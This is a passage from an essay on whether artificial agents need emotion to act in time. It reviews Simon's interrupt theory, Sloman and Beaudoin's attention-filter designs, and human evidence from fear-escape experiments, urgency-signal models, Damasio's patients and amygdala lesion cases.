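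Simon uses "impatience" to mean stopping at a time limit and "discouragement" to mean stopping when everything on a list has been tried, so neither has to be a feeling. He notes that chess programs already had rules of this kind, and he says that a serial processor can serve many goals without any special mechanism for emotion. Pessoa's android in the desert could therefore use satisficing or impatience alone to stop comparing repairs. Simon's theory uses emotion only to explain switching goals, so it doesn't support the idea that ending a search in time requires emotion.

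### Why a queue fails

The simplest way to handle several goals is a queue, in which a new goal waits until the current one is finished. Simon thinks people use queues all the time, along with fixed schedules for regular needs such as sleep. A queue works if the goals together take a small part of the available time and if each one appears long enough before it becomes critical. Hunger, for example, has to start early enough for a person to find food before the body's reserves run out.

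The second condition fails in an emergency. Let R be the time left on the current task, s the time needed to deal with the new goal, and L the time before it is too late. A queue works only if R + s ≤ L. Suppose a man has 40 minutes of letter-writing left when a pan on the stove starts to smoke. It will catch fire in three minutes, and taking it off the heat takes one. If he finished his letters first, he would reach the stove 37 minutes after the fire started. This would be true even if such emergencies happened only once a year and the queue was otherwise almost empty.

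Simon's solution is an interrupt system. Some process must run almost continuously to notice when conditions call for a change, and it must be able to set the current program aside, whether the agent later resumes or abandons it. Noticing can run in parallel with the main task, or a single processor can switch rapidly between the two. If the letter-writer checks the kitchen every p minutes, the condition becomes p + s ≤ L, and R no longer matters. Checking every half minute would leave him time to spare. If each check takes one second, he loses about 3% of his writing time.

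Simon points out that some programs already had simple interrupts. EPAM, a model of how people learn by rote, could stop learning one syllable when the next appeared on a rotating drum. EPAM met both requirements, so an interrupt can exist without anything we would normally call emotion.

### Where the interrupts come from

Simon identifies three sources of urgent needs in people. The first is uncertain events in the environment, which produce "loud" stimuli that warn of danger and are more likely to get attention if they are intense and unexpected. The second is the body, which sends signals when it is running out of something. Each drive grows with the hours of deprivation, generally faster if the body's reserve is smaller, and interrupts when it passes a threshold. The third is memory, as when an association makes a person anxious although nothing around them has changed. Memory can also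 alert people to deadlines that nothing in their surroundings signals, as when someone suddenly remembers that her passport expires tomorrow.

Simon connects these interrupts to emotion through their effects. A sudden intense stimulus replaces the person's current goals with new ones and often arouses the autonomic nervous system, which prepares the body for effort. People also report feelings, which Simon assumes come from the arousal. He thinks the interruption in the brain causes the arousal, because animals still show normal emotional behaviour after surgeons destroy most of the connections between the brain and the autonomic system.

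If Simon has the order right, the redirection of thought does not depend on arousal, which supports the view that an artificial agent could do without arousal. But the same evidence leaves a gap in his theory. It shows that interruption, arousal and feeling often occur together, and a theorist could still call any one of them "emotion", as Simon does with the interruption.

### Interrupting and disrupting

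Hankins objected to Pessoa that panic may block the search for a solution. Simon's answer is that emotional stimuli interrupt behaviour more often than they disrupt it. For example, a trained soldier who hears an aircraft approaching drops what he is doing and begins a long series of useful actions. The response fits the situation because he has inherited or learned it.

Disruption happens when the stimulus is persistent as well as intense. It keeps interrupting the response that it started, so the person never completes an organized reaction. For example, fear may make someone in a burning building look for the stairs, then interrupt her again every few seconds before she has chosen a staircase. On this account, useful fear and panic come from the same mechanism, and panic occurs when the mechanism interrupts too often. This explains how emotion could be both necessary and harmful, but it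 does not show how often emotion helps or harms.

Simon also predicts that practice makes responses less emotional. A beginner who tries to hold a conversation while cycling has to keep breaking off to attend to the road. A skilled cyclist has combined the two tasks into one program, "carry on the conversation while keeping your balance", and rarely needs to stop. Practice also improves the response itself. A beginner often overcorrects, which causes another interruption. Similarly, a salesman finds customers less stressful as he gets better at predicting them.

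Learning does not always have this effect. If someone fails to respond in time and suffers for it, the next response may be hastier and worse. People also learn new reasons to be interrupted, especially by other people, whose reactions are among the hardest things to predict. Simon therefore does not firmly predict whether social life becomes more or less emotional with age, though he thinks emotion typically grows through adolescence and then declines. He supports these claims with everyday examples, not measurements.

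The prediction about practice weakens the claim that timely action needs emotion. A skilled cyclist reacts to the road at least as promptly as a beginner, and with less emotion, because the necessary checks have become part of the task. Simon concludes that emotion accompanies urgent needs that arise unexpectedly and in unfamiliar circumstances. A robot that met only emergencies its designer had foreseen would resemble the skilled cyclist from the start, because the necessary checks would already be part of its task.

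### Insistence and the attention filter

An interrupt system also has to ignore some signals. If the planner acts on a false alarm in the eighth minute, when the price is still 2, it gets 39.1 instead of the 47.8 it would get by continuing. Acting on the alarm loses about 9 points if it is false and gains about 15.5 if it is true, so the planner should act only if alarms of that kind are true more than about 36% of the time.

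Simon's theory contains hints of such a threshold. Each drive has one, and he expects a hungrier rat to be harder to distract from its search for food. Aaron Sloman and his colleagues generalized the idea. In their theory, every new goal receives an insistence, a quick and fallible estimate of its importance and urgency. A variable threshold, called the attention filter, keeps less insistent goals from interrupting current thought.

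Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020), in *Mental Perturbance*, give the example of a hungry agent that detects a rare source of energy. Normally the goal of approaching it would be insistent enough to get attention. But if something is attacking the agent, the filter's threshold is higher, and the agent may not notice that it wants the energy.

The estimate has to be crude because it protects deliberation, which is slow and limited. If an agent deliberated about whether each goal deserved deliberation, that would already be an interruption. A crude estimate is one way to avoid the regress in which an agent calculates how long to calculate. The agent assesses a goal more carefully after it passes the filter, and may then overturn the first estimate. Insistence also need not be a single number. Beaudoin and colleagues suggest that different rules may apply to different objects, so that any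 apparent threat to a parent's child passes the filter.

### The robot nursemaid

Beaudoin and Sloman worked out the design in an imaginary nursery. The nursemaid, an immobile machine outside the room, has to keep a group of robot babies alive. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of battery, become ill or start hitting one another when an area gets too crowded. Simple robot nannies watch them and follow the nursemaid's orders. When a nanny detects a problem, it sends the nursemaid a description of the problem and an intensity computed by a simple rule. The nursemaid uses this intensity as the basis for insistence.

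At time 12 in their scenario, the nursemaid realizes that an area with room for three babies contains four, which produces a signal of intensity 3. At time 14 a nanny reports that a baby has a low battery, which produces a signal of intensity 4. The nursemaid orders a nanny to move one baby out of the crowded area and starts planning the recharge. She keeps monitoring the nursery while she plans, and so at time 16 she infers that another baby is missing. This produces a signal of intensity 5, which interrupts her.

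She asks every nanny for a view of its area and sets herself a reminder to send out a search if the baby does not turn up. Then she goes back to the recharge. She also has to arrange for someone to move a baby out of the recharge area, because the new arrival would overcrowd it. Meanwhile, she overlooks a second baby with a low battery. When the missing baby still has not been found, she sends a nanny to the only section nobody has checked.

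A baby close to a ditch is more urgent. A nanny reports a baby that comes within a set distance of the edge when nobody is carrying it, and the intensity of the signal increases as the distance shrinks. Suppose the intensity is 10 divided by the distance in metres, and the filter's threshold is 6 while the nursemaid plans a recharge. When the baby is two metres from the edge, the intensity is 5, so she goes on planning. At one metre it is 10, so the signal passes the filter and she tells a nanny to carry the baby to the middle of its area. Even without a complete plan, she should be able to issue a few commands that get the nanny moving. If the baby wanders back to safety by itself, she can drop the rescue.

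The rule is fast because it considers only distance, but this can make it wrong. Suppose one baby is three metres from a ditch and approaching it at a metre per second. It will fall in after three seconds, but its signal has an intensity of only 3.3, so the filter blocks it. Another baby is 1.5 metres away and moving at a tenth of a metre per second. It has fifteen seconds left, but its signal has an intensity of 6.7, so the nursemaid attends to it first. The second signal is more insistent despite its lower terminal urgency. A rule that included speed would correct this mistake, but it would take longer to compute and would still miss other things.

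The filter can also let through too many signals. Suppose planning a rescue takes four seconds and another baby comes within a metre of a ditch every three. All the signals have an intensity of at least 10, so they all pass. If each one makes the nursemaid drop her current plan, she will never complete one. She would do better to ignore new signals until she had rescued the current baby, even though the others are in real danger. Beaudoin and Sloman intend the threshold to rise with the importance and urgency of the current goal, which should help. They also suggest that the nursemaid should plan more quickly when time is short, since quicker planning is less likely to be interrupted.

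Beaudoin and colleagues compare this kind of overload with thrashing, in which a computer handles too many tasks with too few resources. The overload also resembles the disruption Simon described, because the signals that should start a response keep preventing it. Beaudoin was still implementing the nursemaid when he and Sloman published the proposal, so the nursery example illustrates how a filter might work but isn't evidence of how well one would perform.

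### Thoughts that keep returning

A thought can interrupt people even after they have decided to ignore it. In *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996) use the word "perturbance" for a partial or total loss of control of attention. In *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, Dan Lloyd describes a perturbance he had while working on his reply. He was watching his small daughter open and close a cabinet door while he thought about the paper's discussion of grief. He imagined losing someone he loved, felt a pang of love for his daughter, and could not go on thinking about the paper.

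To explain perturbance, Beaudoin and colleagues divide the mind into three layers. The reactive layer responds quickly to events and produces motives. The management layer plans, compares and decides. The top layer monitors and controls this thinking, for example by postponing a goal. Perturbance occurs when an insistent motive tends to get into the management layer even when the top layer acts to keep it out.

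The word "tends" matters because someone can be in a state of perturbance even when the thoughts aren't interrupting anything. A man in love may forget about the woman while he lands an aircraft, because the task raises his filter's threshold, but the thoughts tend to return when the threshold falls. Simon treats an emotion as an actual interruption, whereas perturbance is a disposition to be interrupted, so it can last for months.

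Insistence can also fail to match the importance and urgency it is supposed to estimate. Beaudoin and colleagues treat a tune stuck in someone's head as an extreme case of an insistent motive, though the tune may have no importance or urgency. A mechanism that estimates urgency with little computation can thus produce strong interruptions when nothing is urgent.

### By-product or component

These designs have no part labelled "emotion". *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) argues that emotions come from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. Satisfying or frustrating one motive, even in imagination, can disturb the processes that serve other motives. The title is a prediction, not a recommendation. According to Beaudoin and colleagues, Sloman and Croucher thought that robots would have emotional states as a side effect of mechanisms that an autonomous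 agent needs for other reasons. In a Usenet discussion around 1990, Sloman agreed that emotions might emerge from the behaviours a system needs to survive in the real world.

Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), in the IBM research report *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, reply that emotion should be a component. Their best argument is that without a general emotion mechanism, the designer has to foresee every conflict between the system's processes and specify what should happen, whereas a system with one can learn from experience which events are good or bad and how strongly to react. They also argue that emotion coordinates the different layers of the mind, and that leaving it out is risky because the only complete intelligent systems that work so far are living organisms, whose thinking is probably inseparable from emotion.

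The argument about foresight supports the need for learning and for some common measure to compare the demands of different processes. Emotion might provide such a measure, but a designer could also provide one in another way. Alvarado and colleagues accept that someone might give the same function another name. The argument from living organisms is a reason for caution, but it cannot show that no other design would work.

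They also describe Sloman's emergent emotion as a state with no influence on thought, which is unfair to the theory. Nobody designs a computer to thrash, yet thrashing affects what it does. Beaudoin and colleagues make the same point about perturbance, since whatever controls the management layer controls the agent. Both sides can agree that emotional states have effects, but they disagree about whether a designer should build a mechanism to produce them.

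Alvarado and colleagues planned such a mechanism for a system called Joshua Blue. Its memory is a network of linked concepts, each with a positive or negative value that records its emotional significance. The system also has an overall mood and level of arousal. Higher arousal makes a concept more likely to enter awareness, changes how long it stays there, and narrows attention. The researchers say this supplies urgency, so the system does not need to represent it when making decisions.

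That claim is doubtful. A single level of arousal cannot show which of two goals is due first, so something else has to connect the arousal to the right goal at the right time. Arousal also would not rise for a deadline that the system had never learned to treat as a threat. The report gives no measurements of Joshua Blue's performance. Comparing the system with a version held at constant arousal would have been the obvious way to show that the component improves the agent.

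Sloman's position also has a gap. Beaudoin and colleagues argue that certain kinds of agent will necessarily be subject to perturbance because nobody can design a perfect filter. But a filter can make occasional mistakes without causing thoughts that keep returning. The nursemaid, for example, is supposed to record the goals she has dealt with, because several nannies may report the same problem repeatedly. A robot could use such a record to block a goal for an hour after rejecting it. This would reduce perturbance, though it would be risky because the situation might change within the hour.

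If Sloman is right, many bounded agents will have something like emotional states, but to act in time they need the filter and the interrupt, not the states themselves. If Alvarado and colleagues are right, an agent with an emotion component will do better in unfamiliar situations than one without it, but that would not show that every bounded agent needs one.

### Emotions as signals between plans

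The psychologists Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird also gave emotion a specific function in a theory published in 1987. Beaudoin and Sloman describe the theory as treating the mind as a set of modules that must coordinate. When the prospects of a plan change sharply, the mind sends an emotion signal, which contains no message to interpret. The signal locks the modules into one of about five modes: happiness, sadness, anxiety, anger or disgust. Each mode favours certain goals and actions, tends to inhibit the other modes, and serves to organize the change from one phase of a plan to the next.

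The lock usefully extends Simon's interrupt by making further interruptions less likely. A nursemaid who entered an anxiety mode when a baby approached a ditch would stay focused on that danger. The signal should also be fast because it is simple. But a mistaken signal would lock her into the wrong response.

Beaudoin and Sloman object that people change plans constantly without becoming emotional. A traveller who finds her usual road closed takes another one, and her attention may narrow to a few alternatives. Oatley and Johnson-Laird could reply that an emotion also requires a distinctive feeling, bodily changes and characteristic behaviour. But they would have to explain why these accompany some changes of plan and not others. The importance of the plan is not enough to explain the difference, because people can calmly revise their plans for things that matter a great deal to them.

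This objection is convincing against the idea that switching plans is what makes a state emotional, but emotion could still be one of several ways in which people switch. In that case, an artificial agent could be designed to switch plans through an equivalent of emotion, but it would not need one. Beaudoin and Sloman make a similar complaint about Nico Frijda's theory, in which an emotion begins when the mind detects that something the person cares about is at stake. They think this is broad enough to describe motivation in general.

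### A machine that does several things at once

Simon's argument begins with a serial processor, so it might seem not to apply to a computer with thousands of processors. Such a computer could give each new goal its own processor without interrupting its other work.

Simon anticipated part of this. If two processes run in parallel and depend on each other's results, each needs information about how recently the other updated them. The more often they interact, the more precisely something must coordinate their timing, and he thought this coordinator would itself have to be serial. He added that most human actions use a large part of the senses and muscles. People can pat their heads while rubbing their stomachs only because a supervising program synchronizes the two movements.

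His reply works for an agent whose processes depend heavily on one another, but not for one that can keep them separate. A company's computers can answer a customer and check a bank transfer at the same time, so neither task has to interrupt the other. The case for interrupting thought is therefore weaker for some artificial agents than for people.

Even if the nursemaid had a separate planner for every baby, she would still have to share other resources among them, such as the scenario's four nannies, most of which can carry only one baby at a time. If a nanny is carrying one baby to the recharge point when another baby reaches the edge of a ditch, the nursemaid may have to take a nanny away from one of the planners. The agent must still compare the importance and urgency of its goals, but it now interrupts an action instead of a train of thought.

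Beaudoin and colleagues allow for more parallel processing than Simon did, and for motives to have milder effects than interruption. A motive may take up some of a person's capacity while she pursues another goal, or make her think faster, more slowly or more carefully. A worried driver, for example, may keep planning the route but take longer. An artificial agent could do something similar by moving some of its processors from one problem to another.

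### Emotion without interruption

Simon admits in a footnote that his theory probably cannot account for intense aesthetic emotion, such as a listener's response to music, because the bodily arousal in that case does not come from an interruption. The listener may have sat down an hour earlier only to hear the piece.

In *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, Beaudoin brings art back into the theory. He suggests that repetition in music and poetry keeps an expectation active without resolving it, and so captures attention in a controlled way that resembles perturbance. This might explain why a chorus stays in the mind, but it does little to support the connection with urgency, because nothing bad happens if the listener's attention wanders.

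Grief is a harder case because it often does interrupt thought. Memories of the dead person interrupt the mourner's work and keep her awake. But grief may last for months, and it persists even while she concentrates on something else. A disposition fits this better than Simon's single interruptions do. Wright and colleagues explain the returning thoughts as part of a long reorganization of the mind, in which motives formed around the dead person keep producing insistent thoughts after the mourner learns of the death.

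In their commentary, Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996) object that this limits the role of grief to a need for reorganization and neglects other functions grief may have. In *Response to the Commentaries* (1996), Wright and his co-authors acknowledge that their architecture would have to accommodate the phenomena their critics raised, and accept the challenge of showing that it could.

Grief can interrupt a mourner's thoughts when it is too late to act. She may keep thinking of things she wanted to say to the person who died. An agent that used interruption only to act in time would have no reason to keep returning to a goal it could no longer reach.

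## What emotion does to human decisions under time pressure

If emotion gets people to act in time, people should act sooner when they are afraid, and people who have lost an emotion should tend to act too late. Emotion's influence should also do more good than harm, or designers would have little reason to copy it. The evidence on this is patchy. Researchers can't put volunteers in mortal danger, so they use mild electric shocks and simulated attackers, and very few people have lost an emotion in a way that researchers can study.

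### Fear at different distances

Mobbs, Petrovic and colleagues (2007), in *When Fear Is Near*, scanned the brains of 14 volunteers while a virtual predator chased them through a maze. If it caught them, they received one electric shock or three, and they knew beforehand which. While the predator was far away, activity was higher in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is involved in weighing options. As it came closer, activity shifted to the periaqueductal grey, a small midbrain area that controls fast defensive reactions such as freezing and fleeing. The shift was largest when the volunteers expected three shocks. Volunteers who dreaded capture more also had more midbrain activity.

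The result fits the idea that a faster system takes over as time runs out, but it provides little evidence about speed. When the predator was near, the volunteers did not move significantly faster to avoid three shocks than to avoid one. The predator caught them in 62.5% of the three-shock chases and 67% of the one-shock chases, a difference that could be due to chance. The shift itself is also uncertain. *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals* reports more brainstem activity as a threat approached, but no region that was more active when it moved away.

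Maithani and Asthana (2026), in *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment*, measured response times. Their 39 participants explored a simulated city on a desktop screen, where a threatening figure sometimes ran at them. Participants had seven seconds to press one key to fight or another to flee. They took 2.05 seconds on average when the figure was distant and they had room to escape, and 1.58 seconds when it was close and they had none. They rated the close figure as more dreadful, at 7.7 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.8 for the distant one.

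Nearness did not change what participants chose, and they fought in about 70% of the trials in which they responded. Neither choice had any consequences, so there was no right answer and the faster responses can't count as better. A close attacker also leaves visibly less time, which could make even a calm person hurry. The experiment raised dread and shortened the apparent deadline at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

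Threat can slow people's responses. In *Anticipated Threat Amplifies Esophageal Perception in the Absence of Peripheral Change*, participants had to respond when they felt a stimulation in the hand or the oesophagus. Threat made them slower in both places, although the researchers had expected it to make them faster. The task was to detect a signal, not to escape danger, so the speed that people associate with fear may depend on having a suitable action ready.

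### Choosing when to run

Reacting quickly is different from deciding when to act. Qi, Hassabis and colleagues (2018) studied that decision in *How cognitive and reactive fear circuits optimize escape decisions in humans*, using a task in which quick reactions were useless. A virtual predator moved along a runway 90 units long at 4 units a second, then attacked at 10 units a second. Once the attack began, escape was impossible. The 28 participants earned more money the longer they waited before fleeing, but if they waited too long they lost the money from that trial and usually got a shock. The predator's colour told them whether it tended to attack from far away, which left less time to flee, or only at close range. They had to learn from experience roughly when each type would attack.

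Over 96 trials, participants fled earlier when the shock was stronger, but only if the predator attacked late. When it attacked early, the size of the shock made no detectable difference, and the predator caught them about twice as often (in 8 trials on average, compared with 4). So when time was short, their choices stopped reflecting how much was at stake. A quick, crude estimate of urgency would produce this result, although early attacks also left less room for any adjustment.

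The scans showed more activity in the periaqueductal grey and the midcingulate cortex with early attackers, and more in the hippocampus, the posterior cingulate cortex and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with late attackers. Qi and colleagues call these the "reactive fear" and "cognitive fear" circuits. They also calculated the best moment to flee on each trial, based on the participant's observations so far and dislike of shocks. With early attackers, better-timed decisions went with more midcingulate activity, so even the reactive fear circuit seems to adjust its timing to costs and benefits.

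After each trial, the participants rated how hard it had been to escape, not how frightened they were. Mobbs, who worked on both studies, told Caltech that fear can be conscious or subconscious. If so, the experiment concerns circuits for defence and leaves open whether the feeling of fear affected anyone's timing. The scans are also correlational, and the researchers suggest using drugs or magnetic brain stimulation to test what the circuits cause.

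Some fast escapes appear to involve planning. In *Functional sophistication in human escape*, Sporrer, Brookes and colleagues (2023) exposed 59 people to 13 natural threats in immersive virtual reality. Whether and when people fled depended on what the threat was, where it was heading and how soon it would reach them. They updated their goals as the surroundings changed and could add new actions to their escape, which a fixed reflex could not do. This supports Moors's point that behaviour can be both fast and goal-directed.

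### A push that grows with time

People also make quick decisions when there is nothing to fear. According to *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (2015), the dominant theory for nearly 50 years has been that the brain gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches a fixed threshold. This can take a very long time when the evidence is weak. Paul Cisek, David Thura and their colleagues proposed that a growing urgency signal ends the decision process.

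Cisek's group tested the idea with a game in which 15 tokens jump one at a time from a central circle into one of two others. The player guesses which circle will end up with more. After the guess, the remaining tokens move faster, so an early guess leaves time for more rounds, but a late guess is more likely to be right.

In the urgency-gating model, as *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* sets it out, the brain multiplies the current evidence by a signal that increases with time. The person decides when

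E(t) × u(t) ≥ θ

where E is the evidence for one option over the other, u is the urgency signal and θ is the threshold. Suppose u equals the number of seconds since the decision began and θ is 6. The person then needs evidence of 6 to decide after one second, 3 after two seconds and only 1 after six. Strong evidence leads to an early decision, and weak evidence still leads to one eventually. The effect resembles Simon's rule of impatience, except that the pressure to stop builds up gradually.

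*Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* describes recordings by Hanks and colleagues from area LIP, in the parietal cortex, during decisions about which way dots were moving. Part of the neurons' activity built up for both answers regardless of the evidence, and it rose more steeply under pressure to be fast. *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* reports a similar pattern in people. As a deadline approached, they accepted weaker evidence, and brain signals for preparing a movement drew closer to a fixed threshold whatever the evidence was.

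The push to commit also appears in slower choices. *Indecision and recency-weighted evidence integration in non-clinical and clinical settings* describes a version of an information-gathering game in which players drew pieces of information one at a time and could commit to an answer after any draw. Each draw made them more likely to commit, even after the researchers accounted for the strength of the evidence. The length of the game also mattered. Some games ended after 4 to 8 draws and others after 10 to 14, so players had to consider how much longer they could keep drawing.

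### The dispute over urgency signals

In *The computations that support simple decision-making*, Evans, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) compared urgency gating with the older theory and favored the older one. The urgency-gating model claims both that the push to decide grows with time and that the brain relies almost entirely on the latest evidence, because older evidence fades within about a quarter of a second. They found that evidence accumulates without much decay, which counts heavily against the second claim. The first could still be true, because a brain that kept its old evidence could still need less evidence to decide as time passed.

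Thura (2015), in *How to discriminate conclusively among different models of decision making?*, questioned an attempt by Hawkins and colleagues to distinguish between such models by fitting curves to decisions about constant evidence. The objection seems fair, because when the evidence never changes, the latest evidence and the accumulated total favor the same choice. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* describes a different problem, which is that a model with wrong assumptions can make people look as if they are adjusting their thinking when they are not. The paper still accepts that people settle for less confidence as a response deadline approaches.

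The urgency signal is therefore fairly well supported as an explanation of decisions made under a deadline, but much less so as an explanation of all quick decisions. *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* notes that a fixed threshold can be the best policy in stable conditions, while a falling one can be better in complex or changing conditions. People may use both kinds of threshold.

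In people who faced deadlines, changes in pupil size, which researchers often use as a sign of arousal, suggested that a general increase in the brain's responsiveness might produce the urgency signal. This gives some support to a role for emotion, since arousal is one of the usual parts of an emotion. But somebody judging the direction of moving dots has not appraised a danger and need not feel afraid. If any rise in alertness counts as emotion, the claim that people need emotion to act in time becomes much less interesting.

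### Reward and the pace of action

Yael Niv and her colleagues explained speed in another way in *Tonic dopamine* (2007), a theoretical paper about how animals decide how hard to work. Acting quickly takes effort, while acting slowly delays every reward that comes afterwards. If an action takes τ seconds, its cost in the simplest version of the model is

C/τ + R̄τ

C measures how much effort it takes to hurry, and R̄ is the average reward the animal has been getting per second. The first term falls as the animal slows down and the second rises. The total is lowest when τ = √(C/R̄). For example, if C is 8 and R̄ is 2, the best time is 2 seconds. If R̄ rises to 8, the best time falls to 1 second.

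The average reward thus measures how much reward an animal forgoes by spending time on an action. Since the same average applies to everything the animal does, a richer environment should speed up all its actions, including those that earn nothing. Niv and her colleagues suggested that the brain's background level of dopamine represents this average. In a later experiment by Marc Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2011), people responded faster when rewards had recently been more plentiful.

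People may also infer how much a delay matters from other events. *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* reports that participants sped up after a cancelled trial, whereas people usually slow down after a mistake. The experiment had only a few participants, and each seemed to differ from the others in how the amount of evidence they required changed over time.

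An average reward doesn't show which goal is about to expire. A man who spends a dull afternoon writing letters has a low R̄, so Niv's formula alone predicts that he will walk slowly towards a smoking pan. He also needs something that represents the pan's deadline. Even so, the urgency signal and the average reward together undermine the strongest version of the claim about people, that only emotion can make them stop thinking in time.

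### The patient who could not choose a date

The neurologist Antonio Damasio made the best-known case for the opposite view in *Descartes' Error* (1994). His patient Elliot had been a successful businessman until surgeons removed a tumour that had damaged the lower middle part of his frontal lobes. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence, memory and language, but at work he could spend a whole afternoon considering how to sort a set of documents. He lost his job, his savings and his marriage, and he described these losses without distress. When Damasio's team showed him disturbing pictures, Elliot noticed that they no longer moved him as they once would have.

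Damasio's most relevant example for urgency is an unnamed patient with similar damage. Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment, a few days apart. The patient spent almost half an hour going through his other engagements, the likely weather and anything else that might count for or against each date. When Damasio finally told him to come on the second date, he agreed at once.

On an earlier visit the same patient had driven to the hospital on icy roads. He saw a driver ahead of him hit the ice, brake in panic and spin off the road. He then drove over the same patch calmly and without braking, as one should. His lack of emotion may have helped him when he had perhaps a second to act, even though he couldn't stop deliberating when he had plenty of time and almost nothing at stake.

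Damasio's patient already knew how to drive on ice, but nobody had taught him a rule for choosing between two equally good dates. A two-minute limit would have saved him most of the half hour he spent deciding. He evidently did not set one, perhaps because he felt no growing discomfort. These are two anecdotes about one man, and Damasio could not observe the drive.

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When people consider an option, the brain reactivates the bodily state that went with similar outcomes in the past. A sinking feeling in the stomach, for example, marks an option as bad before the person has worked out its consequences. The person can then drop it and spend the available time on the few that remain. The signal can also work without the person being aware of it. Sometimes the brain can simulate the bodily state without changing the body, through what Damasio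 calls an "as-if" loop.

Someone whose feelings about 40 possible repairs let them discard 36 at a glance would certainly save time, because they would have only four left to compare. They would still need a way to know when to stop comparing. It might help if the comparison itself began to feel bad, but that feeling would be separate from their feelings about the repairs.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

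Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues designed the Iowa Gambling Task to test the hypothesis. Players draw 100 cards from four decks. Every card in two of the decks pays $100 in play money, but occasional losses add up to $1,250 for every ten cards, so players lose a net $250. Cards in the other two decks pay only $50, but the losses add up to $250 for every ten, so players gain a net $250. Healthy players usually learn to prefer the decks with the smaller payments. Patients with damage like Elliot's tend to keep drawing from the decks with the larger payments.

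In 1997 Bechara and colleagues measured how much players sweated before each draw. The ten healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from the bad decks, and they started to avoid those decks before they could explain why. The six patients never showed this response. Three of the patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them, while three healthy players never worked it out and still chose well.

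In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the claim that bodily signals came before conscious knowledge by repeating the task with much more detailed questions about the decks. Players could generally say which decks were better by the time they began to favour them, and often consciously knew enough to choose well. The original questions had been too vague to detect this knowledge. Bechara and colleagues replied that conscious knowledge and bodily signals could operate side by side. That is true, but the experiment still can't show that the bodily signals came first, which was its most striking result.

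Another possible explanation for the patients' mistakes is that they had trouble changing their minds. In the original game, the bad decks look better at first because their losses start only after several cards, so players have to abandon an early preference. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy players.

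None of this tells us much about urgency, because the usual task has no time limit and players lose nothing by thinking for another minute before they draw. The task tests whether people learn which options are bad, so even if the role of somatic markers were fully confirmed, we still wouldn't know whether they help people act in time.

### The battery and the horn

Aaron Sloman objected to inferring from brain damage that good decisions depend on emotions. Damage to the frontal lobes could remove both emotional reactions and good decisions because both depend on the damaged tissue, even if the decisions never depended on the emotions. Similarly, when a car's battery goes flat, the horn won't sound and the engine won't start because both need the battery, but a mechanic could remove the horn without affecting the engine.

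Sloman could accept that both emotion and decision-making were impaired in Damasio's patients. He argued that observing the two failures together doesn't show whether one caused the other or both had a common cause. The objection is stronger for robots, because even if emotion and decision-making depend on a shared mechanism in the human brain, an engineer could build them to work separately.

Damasio's best reply is that the damage was selective and the signals came at the right time. General damage would have impaired other abilities too, but Elliot kept his intelligence, memory and language. The healthy gamblers' bodily response also came just before each choice, when a signal would have to arrive to guide it. A response that always preceded successful decision-making, and was absent when decision-making failed, would deserve a closer look as a possible cause.

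This makes a direct connection more plausible but doesn't prove it. The frontal lobes might learn that a deck is bad and then send that result separately to the sweat glands and to the systems that make choices. The obvious test is to block the body's signals while leaving the frontal lobes intact. Nicholas North and Ronan O'Carroll came close to this in 2001. They gave the gambling task to people with spinal cord damage high in the neck, which cuts off much of the brain's information about the body. These people did as well as uninjured players.

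Damasio can answer that some signals still reach the brain by other nerves and that the as-if loop can replace the missing ones. But the more the brain can do without the body, the closer his theory comes to one that Sloman could accept. Without the body, his theory describes a quick evaluation of options, learned from experience, which is useful to a bounded agent and which many computer programs already contain.

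### People without fear

A woman known as S.M. lost both amygdalae, deep brain structures important for fear, to a rare genetic disease. Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2011) took her to an exotic pet shop, where she said she hated snakes but handled one with great curiosity, and the staff had to stop her from touching a tarantula. A man had once held a knife to her throat in a park. She answered him calmly, walked away when he let her go, and walked through the same park the next day.

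S.M.'s case supports a connection between fear and avoiding danger, but it is weaker evidence about speed. She was not slow to reach for the tarantula or to answer the man with the knife. She seems not to have treated these situations as dangerous, so she saw no need to escape quickly. An android with a broken danger detector would fail in the same way, however fast it could think.

In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues had S.M. and two other women with the same damage inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating. All three had a panic attack, compared with only three of twelve healthy volunteers. S.M. grabbed at the mask. A danger signal from inside her body could therefore still control her behaviour, although a snake could not. Simon had treated external dangers and bodily needs as separate sources of interruption, and this case suggests that the brain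 processes them through partly separate routes.

David Terburg and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing action under time pressure. They compared people with damage to the basolateral amygdala with rats in which they had switched off the same region. The threat was imminent but escapable. The rats froze more and escaped less than normal rats. The people startled more strongly than healthy people, a sign that they too remained in a passive state of defence. This part of the amygdala seems to help an animal change from freezing to fleeing, the sort of change a theory of urgency should explain.

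*Human threat circuits* (Bertram, Hoffmann Ayala and colleagues, 2023) reports that threats of pain, an aggressive person and a predator produced different patterns of activity in the amygdala and the hypothalamus, so we should not infer that the amygdala signals urgency of every kind. S.M.'s case concerns the recognition of particular dangers. There is no evidence that she has trouble being on time, and people can meet most deadlines without fear.

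### People without pain

Pain is not usually classed as an emotion, but it also pushes people to act. James Cox and colleagues (2006) studied families in Pakistan in which a genetic mutation left some members unable to feel pain. One boy earned money by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof. All the affected members had injuries to their lips or tongues, mostly because they had bitten themselves as small children.

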